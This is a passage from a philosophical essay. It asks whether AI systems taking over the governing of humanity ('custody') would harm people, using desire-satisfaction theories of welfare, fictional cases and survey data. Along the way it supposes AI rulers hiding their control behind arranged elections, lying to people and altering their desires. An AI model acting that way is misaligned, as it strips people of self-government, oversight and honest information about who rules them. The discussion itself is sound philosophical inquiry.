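Humanity only partly fits Margalit and Raz's description. People belong to it by birth and recognise one another as human at once. But no single human culture shapes people's lives as a national culture does, and being human is rarely an important part of how people see themselves, because it seldom distinguishes them from anyone they meet. Under custody, if AI systems governed and humans did not, being human would distinguish the ruled from their rulers, and people might begin to identify as human, much as subjects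 of an empire have come to think of themselves as a nation.

Even if humanity did qualify, Margalit and Raz's argument would not straightforwardly condemn custody. Their case for self-government is largely instrumental. A group usually needs to run its own affairs to protect its culture and interests, because outsiders tend to understand and care about them less. AI systems that understood human cultures perfectly and protected them well would weaken that case, but the concern with respect would remain. Whether custody insults its subjects may depend on why the AI systems rule, but a person could reasonably find it degrading to live as a ward even of a guardian who means no insult.

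Chen can also make a more modest argument that does not depend on humanity being a single agent. Under retained control she is a citizen with a share in government, whereas under custody others look after her and she has no standing in the decisions that matter most. Her position relative to those in power differs between the two cases, just as the businessman's position relative to his family depends on whether they love him or merely humour him. If his desire for love is about his own life, her desire not to be a ward seems to be about hers.

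The modest argument does not work for everyone who cares about the group. Someone might want only to be a member of the species that runs the galaxy, without caring about helping to run it. This desire passes Overvold's test, but it is close to a rewording of the desire that humans run the galaxy, so a Success Theorist could fairly refuse to count it.

### Who loses by custody

If only desires about one's own life count, custody is still bad in itself for Chen. If her desire has a strength of 50, she loses 100, as she did when every desire counted. This result is secure on Overvold's test. On Parfit's theory, it requires accepting either that citizens share in what their community does or that being a ward is a fact about Chen's own life, and the second claim is hard to deny.

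Ana loses less if only desires about her own life count. Suppose her desire that humans keep control has a strength of 50, and her desire that her own work succeed has a strength of 30. If every desire counted, she would lose 160. On the Success Theory, only the desire about her work counts, so she loses 60. On Overvold's test, she loses that 60 only if what she wants is to be doing work that will succeed, or something else that requires her to exist at the time.

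Dina has no desire about her place in a self-governing people, so she loses nothing unless full information would give her that desire. Overvold would then have to count it, because he looks to what people would want if fully informed.

Ben loses nothing from the end of human control itself, although his desire for it to continue is as strong as Chen's. He can lose indirectly if custody makes him miserable or if the AI systems deceive him about who is in charge, since he probably wants neither to happen to him. If he learns the truth and bears it calmly, an own-life theorist will say his life goes as well for him under custody as it would have under human control.

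## If only aims, or things wanted for one's own sake, count

Overvold's test and Parfit's Success Theory sort desires by what they are about, and both have trouble with children and teams. Dale Dorsey objects to sorting desires this way at all, in a passage that von Kriegstein (2018) quotes in *Scales for Scope*. Suppose two people want to spend their lives vaccinating young children in the world's poorest villages. For one, this might be a lifelong goal on which the success of that life depends, while the other might regard it as a sacrifice for the children. They want the same thing, so what they want cannot explain why success would benefit one of them more than the other.

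A theorist could instead decide which desires count by their place in a person's life or motives, counting only what the person pursues as an aim, only what they want for their own sake, or only what genuinely appeals to them.

### Aims

Griffin compares two of his own desires in a passage that Lukas quotes. He meets a stranger on a train, hears about the stranger's ambitions and wants him to succeed. Griffin also wants his own children to prosper. The stranger's success never becomes one of Griffin's aims, but the prosperity of his own children is a central end, "on the achievement of which the success of my life will turn".

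The philosopher T. M. Scanlon draws a similar contrast. Most people who hope that a distant star contains certain elements gain nothing if it does. But if an astronomer has spent a lifetime on a theory that the star's composition would confirm or refute, the result could make the astronomer's life go better or worse. In *The Status of Well-Being*, Scanlon (1996) concludes that success in one's *rational aims* is an important part of well-being, though not the whole of it. A rational aim is one that a person actually has and has no good reason to revise or abandon. The person must actually have the aim because nobody can pursue everything worthwhile, and choosing what to pursue is a central part of living a life.

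Scanlon uses "aim" broadly. Being a good son can be an aim even if the son never decided to adopt it, and living up to an ideal of honour can be one even though it is not simply a matter of producing results. But some aims hardly affect welfare. On a seaside holiday, he might set out to show his child an unusual bird or to swim every day, and it would be implausible to measure his well-being by adding up such successes. A physics student's small aims, such as finding the right instruments for an experiment, matter more because they serve a larger one. Careers, friendships, marriages and political commitments are also larger aims. They give people reasons to pursue the smaller aims that serve them, and they take priority over unrelated aims that get in the way.

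Ana's career has this structure. Finishing a draft rule on time matters to her because the rule might help keep humans in charge. Ben is more like an admirer Scanlon describes, who wants a woman's struggle and sacrifice to end in success and happiness. If the admirer has no other connection with the woman, what happens to her does not affect the quality of the admirer's life.

Scanlon, who is not a desire theorist, requires that aims be worth pursuing. An awkward result is that whether custody harms Ana depends on whether she was right about politics. A critic who believes that government by humans has no value once AI systems govern better could say that Ana's aim was a mistake and that its failure does her no harm beyond her disappointment. A desire theorist can avoid this by counting every aim a person has, but must then also count the aim of someone who devotes a life to something pointless.

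### Telling aims from other desires

Lukas asks what makes something a central end. He intensely wants to keep his job, and that is one of his ends. He also intensely wants the earth to stay in its orbit for the next few days, but that is not one of his ends, because he doesn't hope to achieve anything by it. So the strength of a desire does not make it an aim. Nor does its importance, since hardly anything matters more to him than the earth's orbit, on which all his other plans depend. Yu adds that people can hold very strongly the desires that Griffin's rule should exclude. Ben, for example, wants human control as much as Ana does.

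Action seems a better guide to which ends are central. Lukas finds it promising to say that a central end is something a person intensely wants and tries to bring about, but he doubts that this makes any difference to welfare. In his extension of Parfit's story, Parfit makes the stranger's cure his goal, offers some encouraging words and goes off to enrol in medical school, where he chokes on a chicken bone and dies. Years later, the stranger remembers the words, and they lift him out of a suicidal depression. He therefore takes his medicine and recovers, which he would not otherwise have done, so Parfit has achieved his end. Lukas sees no reason why anyone who thought the recovery irrelevant to Parfit's welfare in the original story should think it relevant in this one.

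He suggests that achieving an aim usually benefits people more only because they tend to want it more strongly and because pursuing it gives them many further desires to satisfy.

The example is a poor test of aims, however. Parfit does very little for the stranger, and the success comes after Parfit's death, when many philosophers think it is too late to benefit him. Someone who worked on the cure for decades and was still alive when it succeeded would be a better test.

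### Von Kriegstein's scales

Von Kriegstein supplies such a case. He imagines five sequels to meeting the stranger, who recovers in all of them:

1. He never thinks of the stranger again.
2. He reads about the recovery in the local news and is mildly pleased.
3. He secretly gives some money toward the medical bills but never learns the outcome.
4. He starts a research foundation to find a cure and devotes most of his time to it, but never learns the outcome.
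5. He does the same, learns of the recovery from the foundation's records and is elated.

He thinks the recovery makes no difference to his welfare in the first sequel, some difference in the second and third, more in the fourth and a great deal in the fifth. If so, desire theorists may not need a line between desires that count and desires that don't. Every desire theorist needs some way to measure how much a satisfied desire contributes to welfare, and a desire that seems irrelevant may just contribute nothing.

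Von Kriegstein measures a person's attitude toward something they want on one of two scales. If they do not believe it has happened, he uses *conative commitment*, which means acting to bring it about or resolving to do so. If they believe it has happened, he uses *hedonic tone*, which is how pleasant they find it to think about. He chose these scales because he thinks they show how central an attitude is to someone's identity as a being who can be benefited or harmed.

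Neither scale measures what a person would choose. Von Kriegstein would rather have the past century's rise in life expectancy than Germany's victory in the 2014 World Cup, but thinking about the victory gives him more pleasure, so on his theory it does more for his welfare. He sincerely wishes for peace in Ukraine but does not intend to act on that wish. If peace came and he only thought soberly that it was a good thing, then on his theory he would be no better off.

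Ana scores very high on commitment. She would benefit from continued human control even if her own rules did not contribute to it, because her commitment to the outcome is what counts. Ben scores zero unless he has resolved to act if the need arises. Being the sort of person who would act in the right circumstances is not enough.

Counting only aims seems harsh on people who can do nothing to get what they want. Von Kriegstein considers someone who plans to buy a pair of jeans next week and whose friend has an incurable disease. The person is committed to getting the jeans but not to the friend's recovery, because it is impossible, yet the recovery obviously matters more. He answers that the person is probably deeply unhappy about the illness, which lowers their welfare far more than the jeans could raise it. Adding something for what the person would do if a cure were possible would count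 the same concern twice.

The answer works for a friend who grieves, and for Ben if custody would make him miserable. But on von Kriegstein's theory, Ben would lose nothing if he took the news calmly or if the AI systems took over in secret. Most people are in his position, since hardly anyone can do much about who governs civilisation. For them, the theory makes the harm of custody depend almost entirely on how it feels, as hedonism does. A prisoner who resolves to join the resistance on release would still have some commitment, but someone who sees no prospect of ever acting may have nothing to resolve to do.

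Ben could also make custody worse for himself by opposing it. If he campaigned against it for years and lost, he would have failed at an aim he wouldn't have had if he had stayed at home. This is plausible, because people who devote themselves to a cause seem to have more to lose.

### For whose sake

Barrett focuses on a person's motives rather than their actions. Philosophers usually describe a desire as a three-part relation in which a person *A* wants an object *x* with strength *s*. Barrett adds a fourth element, the target *t* for whose sake *A* wants *x*, and writes the relation as D(*A*, *x*, *s*, *t*).

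His main example is a woman up for a prestigious award who accuses her father of wanting her to win for his sake and not hers. Whether or not she is right, the father has the desire, he wants her to win, and he may want it just as strongly, so none of these facts can explain her complaint. People can also want something for more than one person's sake. If you and a partner will share the credit for a project, you might want it to succeed mostly for yourself and slightly for your partner, or the other way round. Some desires may have no target, such as a wish for there to be beauty in the world.

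A sceptic might explain the father's case without targets. Perhaps he wants the warm glow of a successful parent, and wants the award only as a means to it. Barrett replies that this cannot explain every case. When a friend's child is in danger, you might want the child to be safe for the child's sake, for your friend's sake or for nobody's in particular, and in each case you could want it as an end. So an intrinsic desire can still be for someone's sake.

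Barrett proposes that something is good for a person to the extent that the person intrinsically wants it *for his or her own sake*. Parfit presumably wants the stranger to recover for the stranger's sake, so by this rule the recovery does not benefit him. Likewise, a person who wants the war in Ukraine to end for the sake of those suffering in it does not benefit when it ends.

The rule handles families better than an own-life restriction does. In close relationships, people come to want things to go well for each other partly for their own sake, as when a parent admits to being selfish and asks a child to wear a helmet "for me". So if an exiled father wanted his child to live, and not just to have been a good parent, the child's death can be bad for him. The rule also handles duty better. If Ben ruined his health doing his duty to later generations, and wanted to do it for their sake, doing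 it would not make up for the lost health. But a person who wants to be morally upright for his or her own sake does benefit from becoming so, as from any other personal achievement.

### Objections to Barrett's rule

Barrett suspects that many philosophers have thought of this rule and dismissed it as too easy. They might object that targets were invented just to exclude awkward cases. He answers that people need targets to describe the father and the shared project, whatever they think about welfare.

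Critics could also call the rule incomplete, because Barrett does not define what it is to want something for someone's sake. He thinks that wanting something in this way may be a basic psychological fact that can't be defined further, as many philosophers believe the strength of a desire is. If someone finds a definition, Barrett can add it to the rule.

A more serious objection is that the rule is circular. If wanting something for my own sake just means wanting what is good for me, the rule defines what is good for me in terms of what is good for me. Barrett replies that the target of a desire is a fact about a person's psychology, not about what really benefits anyone. For example, I can want something for your sake even if it does you no good.

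A critic might then say that wanting something for your sake means wanting it *because I think* it is good for you. Barrett denies that even this definition would be strictly circular, since it explains welfare by people's thoughts about welfare, not by welfare itself. He also thinks the definition is false. A parent might tell a grown child who is enjoying a life of debauchery and villainy, "I want you to be a good person, for your sake, even if it makes you worse off." The parent's statement makes sense, but it would not if wanting something for a person's sake always meant thinking it would raise that person's welfare.

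These replies seem to succeed, but some cases remain puzzling. Suppose you want a stranger on a train to recover *for your own sake*. The rule implies that the recovery benefits you, which may sound as odd as Parfit's original example. Barrett says that this sounds odd only until we explain how you came to have the desire. If you felt that the stranger was a kindred spirit and came to care about them as you would about a close friend, it is plausible that you benefit. Without some such explanation, the desire is so strange that he would treat it as worthless, and worthless desires are a separate problem.

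Von Kriegstein objects to Wayne Sumner's proposal to exclude desires that people have on disinterested grounds, and his objection would apply to this rule too. A desire can be "self-interested" because the person wants something for himself or herself, or because satisfying it benefits the person, and a desire can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other. Many parents want their children to prosper entirely for the children's sake, and von Kriegstein thinks it would be a mistake to say that only the more selfish parents benefit when their children prosper. Barrett can reply that a loving parent nearly always wants this for the parent's own sake as well as the child's. That may be true, but it makes the parent's benefit depend on the part of the motive that is least like devotion to the child.

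### Wanting humanity to stay free for one's own sake

Suppose someone says, "I want humanity to stay free, for my own sake." The speaker may only fear what AI rulers would do, in which case the desire is for safety, and custody satisfies it. Or the speaker may want to be a member of a free people, as Chen does. That desire is about the speaker, so both Barrett's rule and an own-life restriction can count it.

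The two rules disagree if the speaker means the words literally and wants humanity to be free, whatever happens to the speaker, but for the speaker's own sake. An own-life theorist would exclude this desire because it is about humanity. Barrett would count it if some story makes it intelligible. For example, a person could feel about humanity, perhaps after a lifetime of studying its history, the way some people feel about their country. They feel about it as others feel about their family, and take its defeats personally even when they live abroad and suffer none of the consequences. Without such an attachment, wanting humanity's freedom for one's own sake would be as puzzling as wanting an unknown passenger's recovery for one's own sake.

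Ben can't make his desire count by adding "for my own sake" to it. Lukas could turn a wish about a stranger into a wish about Parfit's life by rewording it, but the target of a desire depends on why the person cares, not on how they describe it. However, targets are hard to check. Two people might vote, give and talk alike while wanting human control for different people's sakes, and they might not be sure of their own motives. A rough test is to imagine no longer caring what happens to oneself. Ben's hopes for later generations should survive this, whereas a desire he had only for his own sake should fade.

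### Conviction and attraction

People also differ in how they want human control. Heathwood distinguishes two senses of "want". In the *behavioural* sense, people want whatever they are disposed to try to get, and their strongest want is for whatever they would choose first. In the *genuine-attraction* sense, people want what appeals to them and what they look forward to with some enthusiasm or pleasure.

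Heathwood takes an example from Justin Gosling, who has worked all morning and longs for a walk in the country. Gosling gets a note from an acquaintance who is deeply depressed, and reluctantly goes to keep him company. He chose to go, so in the behavioural sense he wanted to go more than he wanted the walk. Yet he could truthfully say that he didn't want to go at all, because nothing about the visit attracted him. Heathwood holds that only attraction counts toward welfare, so going does not benefit Gosling merely because he chose it.

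A conviction that humans ought to govern themselves can be a desire in either sense. Someone might sign petitions and vote for candidates who promise to limit AI, while feeling about human control as Gosling felt about the visit. Custody would then violate the person's principle without frustrating any desire that counts toward their welfare. Another person with the same opinion might be thrilled that people decide together what to become, and appalled at the idea of living as a ward. Heathwood excludes a person's ideals only when the person subscribes to them "coolly or grudgingly."

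How people feel also depends on how likely something seems. Heathwood discusses Fred Feldman's example of Lois, who is looking at a dinosaur skeleton in a museum when she overhears someone say how horrible it would be to be eaten by one. She agrees, and she would choose avoiding this over almost anything else. But she feels no relief, because she knows it will never happen. On Heathwood's theory, satisfying this desire does her no good.

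People who have never doubted that humans will stay in charge may be like Lois, taking no pleasure in human control and so gaining nothing from it while it lasts. Custody could still make them worse off, just as Lois would be if the dinosaur came to life, because they might then desperately want things to be different. If someone had no attraction to human control until it ended and then wanted it back with a strength of 50, the loss from custody would be 50. Someone who had cherished it just as strongly all along would lose 100.

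This distinction would not solve the scope problem, and Heathwood does not offer it as a solution. Parfit feels real sympathy for the stranger, so his desire is probably a genuine attraction. If the thought of later generations running their own world moves Ben as much as it moves Ana, his desire counts as much as hers.

Heathwood's and von Kriegstein's views conflict over a dutiful official who works for human control for thirty years without enthusiasm and fails. Von Kriegstein's view implies that the official has lost a great deal, because few people are more committed, while Heathwood's implies that the official has lost nothing in this respect. Both judgements have some appeal. The official's work has failed, but if the official never cared about it, that seems more like wasted effort than a personal misfortune.

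### Who loses under each rule

The table shows the loss from custody if each person's desires keep the strengths used earlier. Suppose that Ana's desire for human control has a strength of 50, of which only 10 is for her own sake, and that her desire for her work to succeed has a strength of 30, of which 25 is for her own sake. The rest of each desire is for the sake of others.

| | Only aims count | Only what one wants for one's own sake counts | Only genuine attractions count |
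|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 160 | 70 | 160 if both desires are heartfelt |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 100 if his desire is heartfelt |
| Chen | 0, or up to 100 if citizenship is an aim of hers | 100 | 100 |
| Dina | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If Ben began to campaign for human control, it would become one of his aims, and custody would be bad for him on the first rule. Custody would still not be bad for him on Barrett's rule, as long as he campaigned only for the sake of later generations.

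Chen's case depends on how broadly one understands aims. She hates the idea of being a ward, but she has not worked to prevent it. If she votes, follows public debates and tries to be a good citizen, then belonging to a self-governing people may be an aim of hers in Scanlon's sense, as being a good son is for others. Scanlon observes that people must feel a group's losses as their own to be loyal members of it. But he doesn't think they need to work out how much their own well-being is involved, so he leaves open how much Chen would lose.

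The rules differ most about a selfless Ana. Barrett describes a friend who campaigns for a local ordinance for the sake of disadvantaged neighbours, and he accepts that passing it would not add to the friend's welfare. If Ana had spent her career on human control solely for the sake of others, its defeat would not lower her welfare on his rule, but would lower it by 160 if aims count. He could say that hardly anyone works for decades without coming to want success partly for themselves. That would make the case rare, but it would not make his rule's verdict on it more plausible. Few people would ask for whose sake the astronomer had studied the star before agreeing that the theory's failure was bad for the astronomer. If we don't need to ask that about the astronomer, it is hard to see why the answer should decide whether Ana loses anything when her life's work fails.

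## Whether the person must know, and must still want it

A scope rule settles which desires count toward a person's welfare, but not when their satisfaction or frustration affects the person. In the basic version of the case, custody begins during people's lives and they all know about it. But AI systems might hide that they rule, or take over only after someone has died. People might also grow up under custody, as Dina does, and never want anything else.

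Suppose that the scope rule counts Ben's desire for human control, which has a strength of 50, so that open custody costs him 100.

### Harm that nobody notices

Under hidden custody, elections and parliaments would continue, but AI systems would arrange the results. Ben would still believe that humans were in charge.

Many philosophers accept that people can be harmed without knowing it. Nagel's businessman seems worse off because his family only pretends to love him, though he never finds out. Joel Feinberg described a person who is scorned in a distant part of the country because of lies someone spread there, and who never hears of it. Griffin, quoted in Heathwood's *Desire-Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2005), thinks that if someone cheats you out of an inheritance you never expected, you are worse off even if you don't know.

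These cases support Chen's complaint more directly than Ben's, because under hidden custody AI systems would be humouring her, whereas Ben is concerned for later generations.

The intuition about the businessman may be unreliable. Weijers (2017), in *Has the deceived businessman been deceiving philosophers?*, discusses Kagan's version, in which two men die equally content but only one was right about his family and business. Most people would prefer the life without deception. Weijers replies that this life has everything the other has plus an extra with no downside, so anyone who isn't completely certain that only experiences matter should choose it to be safe. He adds that readers find it hard to believe that so much deception would never spoil an embrace, and that they cannot forget what the man doesn't know.

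Life is equally comfortable under custody and retained control, so a reader can prefer human control without giving anything up. That preference is therefore weak evidence that hidden custody harms anyone. Weijers recommends making people trade one good against another. In his example, a wife loves sharing her atheism with her husband, who becomes religious and hides it until they die. His new faith makes him more attentive, so she is happier than she would have been without the deception. Similarly, one could ask whether Ben would be better off under hidden custody if it also gave him slightly better health. If people still said no, that would be much stronger evidence that unnoticed facts affect welfare.

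### What ordinary people think

In several surveys, researchers have asked people without philosophical training to judge such cases. Kneer and Haybron (2024), in *Happiness and well-being*, described a man who feels cheerful and satisfied only because he does not know that his family and friends despise him. Participants rated his life before and after they learned of the deception. His state of mind mattered most to every rating, but the deception affected whether people thought he was "doing well" or had a "good life" more than whether they called him "happy". For about two thirds of participants, "happy" did not depend on outside conditions.

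These results suggest that many people think an unnoticed misfortune can make a life somewhat worse. But the misfortune was contempt for the man himself, so the study is more relevant to Chen's position than to Ben's.

In *The Folk Theory of Well-Being*, Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues (2024) compared happiness directly with getting what one wants. In their first study, 1,253 people recruited online each read one story about a man called Richard and rated how well his life went for him, from 1 to 7. Richard was a painter, an investor or a soccer player, depending on the story. The researchers varied his happiness, his achievement or whether he had wanted his career, and held the other two constant.

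| What varied | Average rating when low | When neutral | When high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 3.9 | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| Achievement | 5.4 | 5.9 | 6.7 |
| Getting what he wanted | 5.6 | 5.6 | 6.5 |

In the second study, 1,128 people judged stories about people who had some of these goods but not others. In one, a cheerful small-town ballet teacher had always wanted to be a famous ballerina in Paris. In another version, she was that ballerina but was miserable. Happy people who lacked what they wanted received an average rating of 5.6, and unhappy people who had what they wanted received 3.7.

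The people in these stories knew how their careers had turned out, so the results apply to open custody, not hidden custody. The results suggest that most people would think a cheerful Ben was living fairly well under AI rule, though less well than if he had what he wanted. Philosophers seem to give happiness less weight. Bronsteen and his co-authors cite a survey of professional philosophers in which 13 percent accepted hedonism, 19 percent a desire theory and 53 percent an objective list.

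### Forrester's awareness requirement

Forrester (2023), in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, argues that people benefit from a satisfied desire only while they are aware that they have what they want. Awareness here means conscious knowledge, so a lucky guess isn't enough. Forrester thinks this explains why the stranger's recovery doesn't benefit Parfit, who never hears of it, and that Parfit would benefit if he did. If this is right, a theorist doesn't need to decide which desires are about a person's own life.

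To support this diagnosis, Forrester imagines an author under a repressive regime who wants nothing more than to publish a manuscript. A friend smuggles it abroad, where it is a great success, but the author never hears of it. The desire is about the author's own life, yet Forrester thinks the author gains no more than Parfit does.

Another argument concerns someone whose desires are all satisfied but who believes that none of them are, and who is miserable every day. A theorist who ignores awareness must say that this person has a perfect life, which is hard to believe. Forrester also points out that without an awareness requirement, people should happily accept a dollar to forget that their desires are satisfied.

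Yu could explain these cases by appealing to a hidden desire to know. Forrester replies with a pair of worlds like Lukas's, except that the number of atoms is prime in only one of them. Each world contains a duplicate of Parfit who wants the number to be prime and never finds out whether it is. If the desire about atoms has a strength of 10 and the desire to know has a strength of 1, Yu must assign a welfare score of 9 to the man in the prime world and −11 to the other, though their lives seem equally good. Forrester adds that a dog may want its owner to be home without having any concept of knowledge. If the owner is hiding in the bathroom, the dog seems no better off until it finds out, and a hidden desire to know cannot explain why.

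The dog example is a good objection to Yu, but it doesn't settle the question for people with long-term ambitions. Many readers will think that the author's life went better because the book succeeded, and Forrester admits that intuition alone can't decide this.

On Heathwood's 2005 theory, people benefit when they want something and believe they have it, whether or not they do. Forrester objects that people could then improve their lives by deceiving themselves, and that the experience machine would be good for them. Desire theorists would then have to give up the experience machine as an argument against hedonism, and it is one of their main ones.

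The views have very different implications for hidden custody. Forrester states the requirement for benefits, and a theorist could choose whether to extend it to harms.

| What knowledge is required | Loss to Ben from open custody | Loss to Ben from hidden custody |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Awareness for benefits only | 100 | 100 |
| Awareness for benefits and harms | 100 | 50 |
| Belief alone | 100 | 0 |

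If awareness matters for both benefits and harms, Ben loses the 50 he would have gained from knowing that humans were in control, but custody he doesn't know about does not lower his welfare further. The businessman likewise misses the benefit of real love without suffering a further harm. This compromise seems less reasonable when we consider telling Ben the truth. Telling him would lower his welfare by another 50, so AI systems that had already taken control would benefit him by lying. Ben might object that he strongly wants people not to deceive him, but as long as the lie worked, the frustration of that desire would not count either.

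Awareness also matters when humans really are in control. According to Forrester, someone who wrongly believes that AI systems have secretly taken over gains nothing from human control. Two people in the same self-governing society could want human control equally, yet only the one who trusts the society's institutions would benefit.

### Custody after death

Suppose Ben dies in 2040 and AI systems take control in 2060. Heathwood illustrates the general problem with the example of Billy, who badly wants the Dodgers to win the World Series but dies before the season starts. A simple desire theory implies that it is bad for Billy if they lose.

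The case for posthumous harm starts from harm that the person never notices. Imagine that Ben is still alive in 2060 but lives alone on a remote island, where no news of custody reaches him. If custody harms him there, it does so without changing his body, his mind or anything he experiences, so it is hard to see why it would matter if he had died earlier. Feinberg and Parfit both defended posthumous harm in 1984, and *Welfare and Harm After Death* adds an argument of the same form as theirs. Anyone who accepts an awareness requirement for harms can reject the starting point and deny that custody harms Ben on the island.

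Opponents ask when the harm could occur, a question the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the *timing puzzle*. A harm seems to require someone to suffer it and a time when they do. After 2060 Ben no longer exists, and before 2040 custody has not happened.

One answer is that Ben was harmed during the years when he had the desire. Without changing the past, custody makes it true that he spent those years wanting something that was not going to happen, just as a bridge's later collapse makes it true that its engineer was working on a bridge that would fail.

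Forrester prefers *concurrence*, the view that people benefit only at times when they both want something and have it. One argument is that a benefit should be in proportion to the desire, so someone who dreamed of being an astronaut as a child but no longer cares gains nothing by becoming one now. Another is that a woman might long for the city while she lives in the country, and long for the country as soon as she moves. She gets everything she wants at some point, but never while she wants it, and it would not comfort her to hear that each desire had been or would be satisfied.

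Forrester thinks concurrence has the advantage of excluding harm after death, since the dead want nothing. But whether it excludes harm to Ben depends on how one describes his desire. "Humans are in control" can be true in 2030 and false in 2060, whereas "Humans are in control in 2060" is true at every time or at none. If Ben wants the second, custody in 2060 makes it false even in 2030, when he is alive and wants it to be true, so the desire and its frustration coincide during his life. Forrester accepts that, for desires about a particular time, concurrence gives the same results as the view that people benefit whenever they have the desire. So the awareness requirement, not concurrence, has to exclude the harm in this case, because in 2030 Ben does not know who will be in control thirty years later.

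| When a desire affects a person | Loss to Ben from custody in 2060 |
|---|---|
| While he has the desire | 100, which falls on the years before 2040 |
| While what he wants is or is not the case | 100, or 0 if harm can fall only on the living |
| Only while both coincide | 0, or 100 if he wanted humans to be in control in 2060 in particular |
| Only while both coincide and he is aware of it | 0, unless he learns before he dies that custody is coming |

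The exception in the last row could be important. If everyone knew in 2035 that AI systems would soon take over, the news could harm Ben while he was alive. Samuel Scheffler's work on humanity's future suggests that the news might also undermine what Ben was doing at the time.

Another worry is that posthumous harms could add up. In *Posthumous Repugnancy*, Kultgen (2022) asks whether enough minor harms after death could make an exceptionally good life not worth living. Ben may have hundreds of hopes for the coming centuries, and custody might frustrate most of them. A theorist can limit the harm with a formula that Heathwood sets out, which weights a frustrated desire by its strength and how long the person had it. A thousand years of custody would then be no worse for Ben than one year, if either was enough to frustrate the desire. But the formula does not limit how many separate hopes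 can count against him.

Ordinary judgements give some support to the view that events after death can harm a person. Rozin and Stellar (2009) report in *Posthumous events affect rated quality and happiness of lives* that such events affected how undergraduates rated the quality and happiness of a life. The effect on happiness ratings is a reason for caution, because events after death cannot change how happy someone was. The students may have been judging the whole life as a story rather than the person's welfare.

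### A change of heart

People can also lose a desire before it is satisfied. Heathwood imagines Ellie, who as a teenager wants rock 'n' roll at her fiftieth birthday party and goes on wanting it for decades. A month before the party, she realises that she now finds it loud and annoying and prefers easy listening. If a desire's weight depends partly on how long she has had it, the old desire outweighs the new one, so rock 'n' roll would be better for her even though she would be miserable. Heathwood thinks it obvious that easy listening would be better for her.

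Parfit observed that some desires are conditional on our still having them when the time comes. Someone who wants to swim when the moon rises probably wants to do so only if they still feel like it then. But the young Ellie might want rock 'n' roll at fifty even if she prefers easy listening by then, and easy listening would still be better for her.

Ben's desire is probably unconditional too. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, notes that ideals are usually unconditional. For example, a person can want to be honest in the future even if by then they no longer care about honesty. Likewise, Ben may want humans to stay in control even if he later prefers AI rule. If Ellie's case is a good guide, his old desire will nonetheless stop affecting his welfare once he changes his mind. Concurrence explains this well, but it also means that AI systems could end the harm to Ben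 by changing what he wants.

### The desire machine

*The Desire Machine* describes an extreme case of this possibility, a machine that alters people's brains so that they want everything that happens. When they return to the real world, nothing frustrates them, but they lose any motivation to change things and sink into lethargy. Unlike Nozick's experience machine, this one really satisfies people's desires, so it seems a desire theorist must recommend it.

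Judging a change of desires by the desires a person had beforehand makes almost every change look like a mistake, because people who lose a desire usually become less likely to get what they wanted. By that standard, adults should have kept the ambitions they had at five. Judging the change by the desires a person has afterwards makes the best desires the ones that are easiest to satisfy, and the easiest of all are desires for what is already the case.

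One reply is that people should change their desires only in ways that fit coherently with their other desires. The machine's changes are too sudden and too large to pass this test. But the changes between childhood and middle age fail it too, and a person with no desires at all is coherent. The reply also addresses only whether someone should enter the machine, not why their life afterwards would be worse even though more of their desires would be satisfied.

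*The Desire Machine* therefore recommends giving a satisfied desire more weight the more *fitting* it is, that is, the more its object deserves to be wanted. Wanting every injustice that occurs is not fitting, so satisfying that desire adds little or nothing to a person's welfare. The drawback is that this standard does not depend on what the person actually wants, which brings the theory closer to an objective list. The standard can still vary between individuals, since dog food is worth wanting for a dog but not for its owner.

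Dina is not much like someone leaving the machine. She has friends and plans, wants many things she doesn't yet have, and works to get them. She has adapted to custody only in the sense that nothing in her upbringing led her to want human control, and nobody removed a desire she already had.

### What Dina would otherwise have wanted

Dina seems unharmed because custody frustrates none of her desires. But if humans had kept control, she might have grown up with a desire for self-government as strong as Chen's, and retained control would have satisfied it. (Other people would probably have been born instead, but suppose that she would exist in both futures.)

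Bykvist offers a way to compare lives in which a person would have different attitudes. He imagines someone who will wish they were single if they marry, and wish they were married if they stay single. Neither set of preferences seems authoritative about which life is better.

A life seems good for a person if they favour it while living it. One life also seems better for them than another if they would prefer it whichever of the two they led. Bykvist assigns numbers to a person's attitudes to show that these principles can conflict. A positive number means the person favours a life, a negative number means they dislike it, and zero means they are indifferent.

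| | Attitude to life 1 | Attitude to life 2 |
|---|---|---|
| While living life 1 | 0 | −2 |
| While living life 2 | 8 | 6 |

The person would prefer life 1 in either case. But they would be indifferent to life 1 while living it, and glad of life 2 while living that. Bykvist gives up the principle about preferences and compares the lives by the person's attitude to each while living it. By that measure, life 2 is better, by 6 to 0.

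He rejects judging every life by the desires a person actually has, because which life was better would then depend on which one happened. If custody came about, Dina would count as having lost nothing, because of her indifference. If humans kept control and she came to love self-government, custody would count as a terrible alternative for her.

On Bykvist's view, the horror a self-governing Dina would have felt at custody does not count against it. Bykvist instead compares how much she favours her life under custody with how much she would have favoured a self-governing one. Equal comforts do not settle the comparison, because she might have been more devoted to a life that included self-government, or she might have found public affairs tiresome. Bykvist says his view leaves unresolved the problem of creating and satisfying new desires, and Dina's case depends on that problem.

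### Satisfying desires and creating satisfied ones

Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, distinguishes two versions of the desire theory. On the *proactive* view, people benefit from acquiring new desires that are then satisfied. On the *reactive* view, they can benefit only from the satisfaction of desires they already have. Suppose that Dina would have wanted human control with a strength of 50 if humans had kept it. On the proactive view, she would have gained 50 from that satisfied desire, so custody leaves her 50 worse off unless it gives her other satisfied desires instead. On the reactive view, she loses nothing by never acquiring the desire.

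The proactive view explains why you benefit a friend by introducing them to a hobby they will come to love, and why something is missing from the life of a person who cares about hardly anything. It also explains why death is bad for a newborn baby, who has no desires about the years ahead. The survey about Richard gives the view some support. People rated his life as going better when he had always wanted his career (6.5) than when he had no particular desire for any career (5.6), although his happiness and success were the same.

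An example from Parfit supports the reactive view. He imagines injecting someone with a drug that makes her wake each morning with a strong desire for more of it, which she can satisfy at once. It is hard to believe that this benefits her. More generally, the reactive view fits the idea that what is good for people must suit them as they are. Dietz quotes Rosati's remark that a person who acquires desires through hypnosis or indoctrination "has been made to fit them".

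But the reactive view is hard to state. Suppose a hypnotist makes a woman want to own *The Song of Roland*. Even if the hypnosis did her no good, owning the book would now benefit her. A friend who knew about the hypnosis in advance could also benefit her by ordering the book early. So the new desire seems to count, which the reactive view was supposed to deny.

Dietz tests several ways out, and they give different results for Dina.

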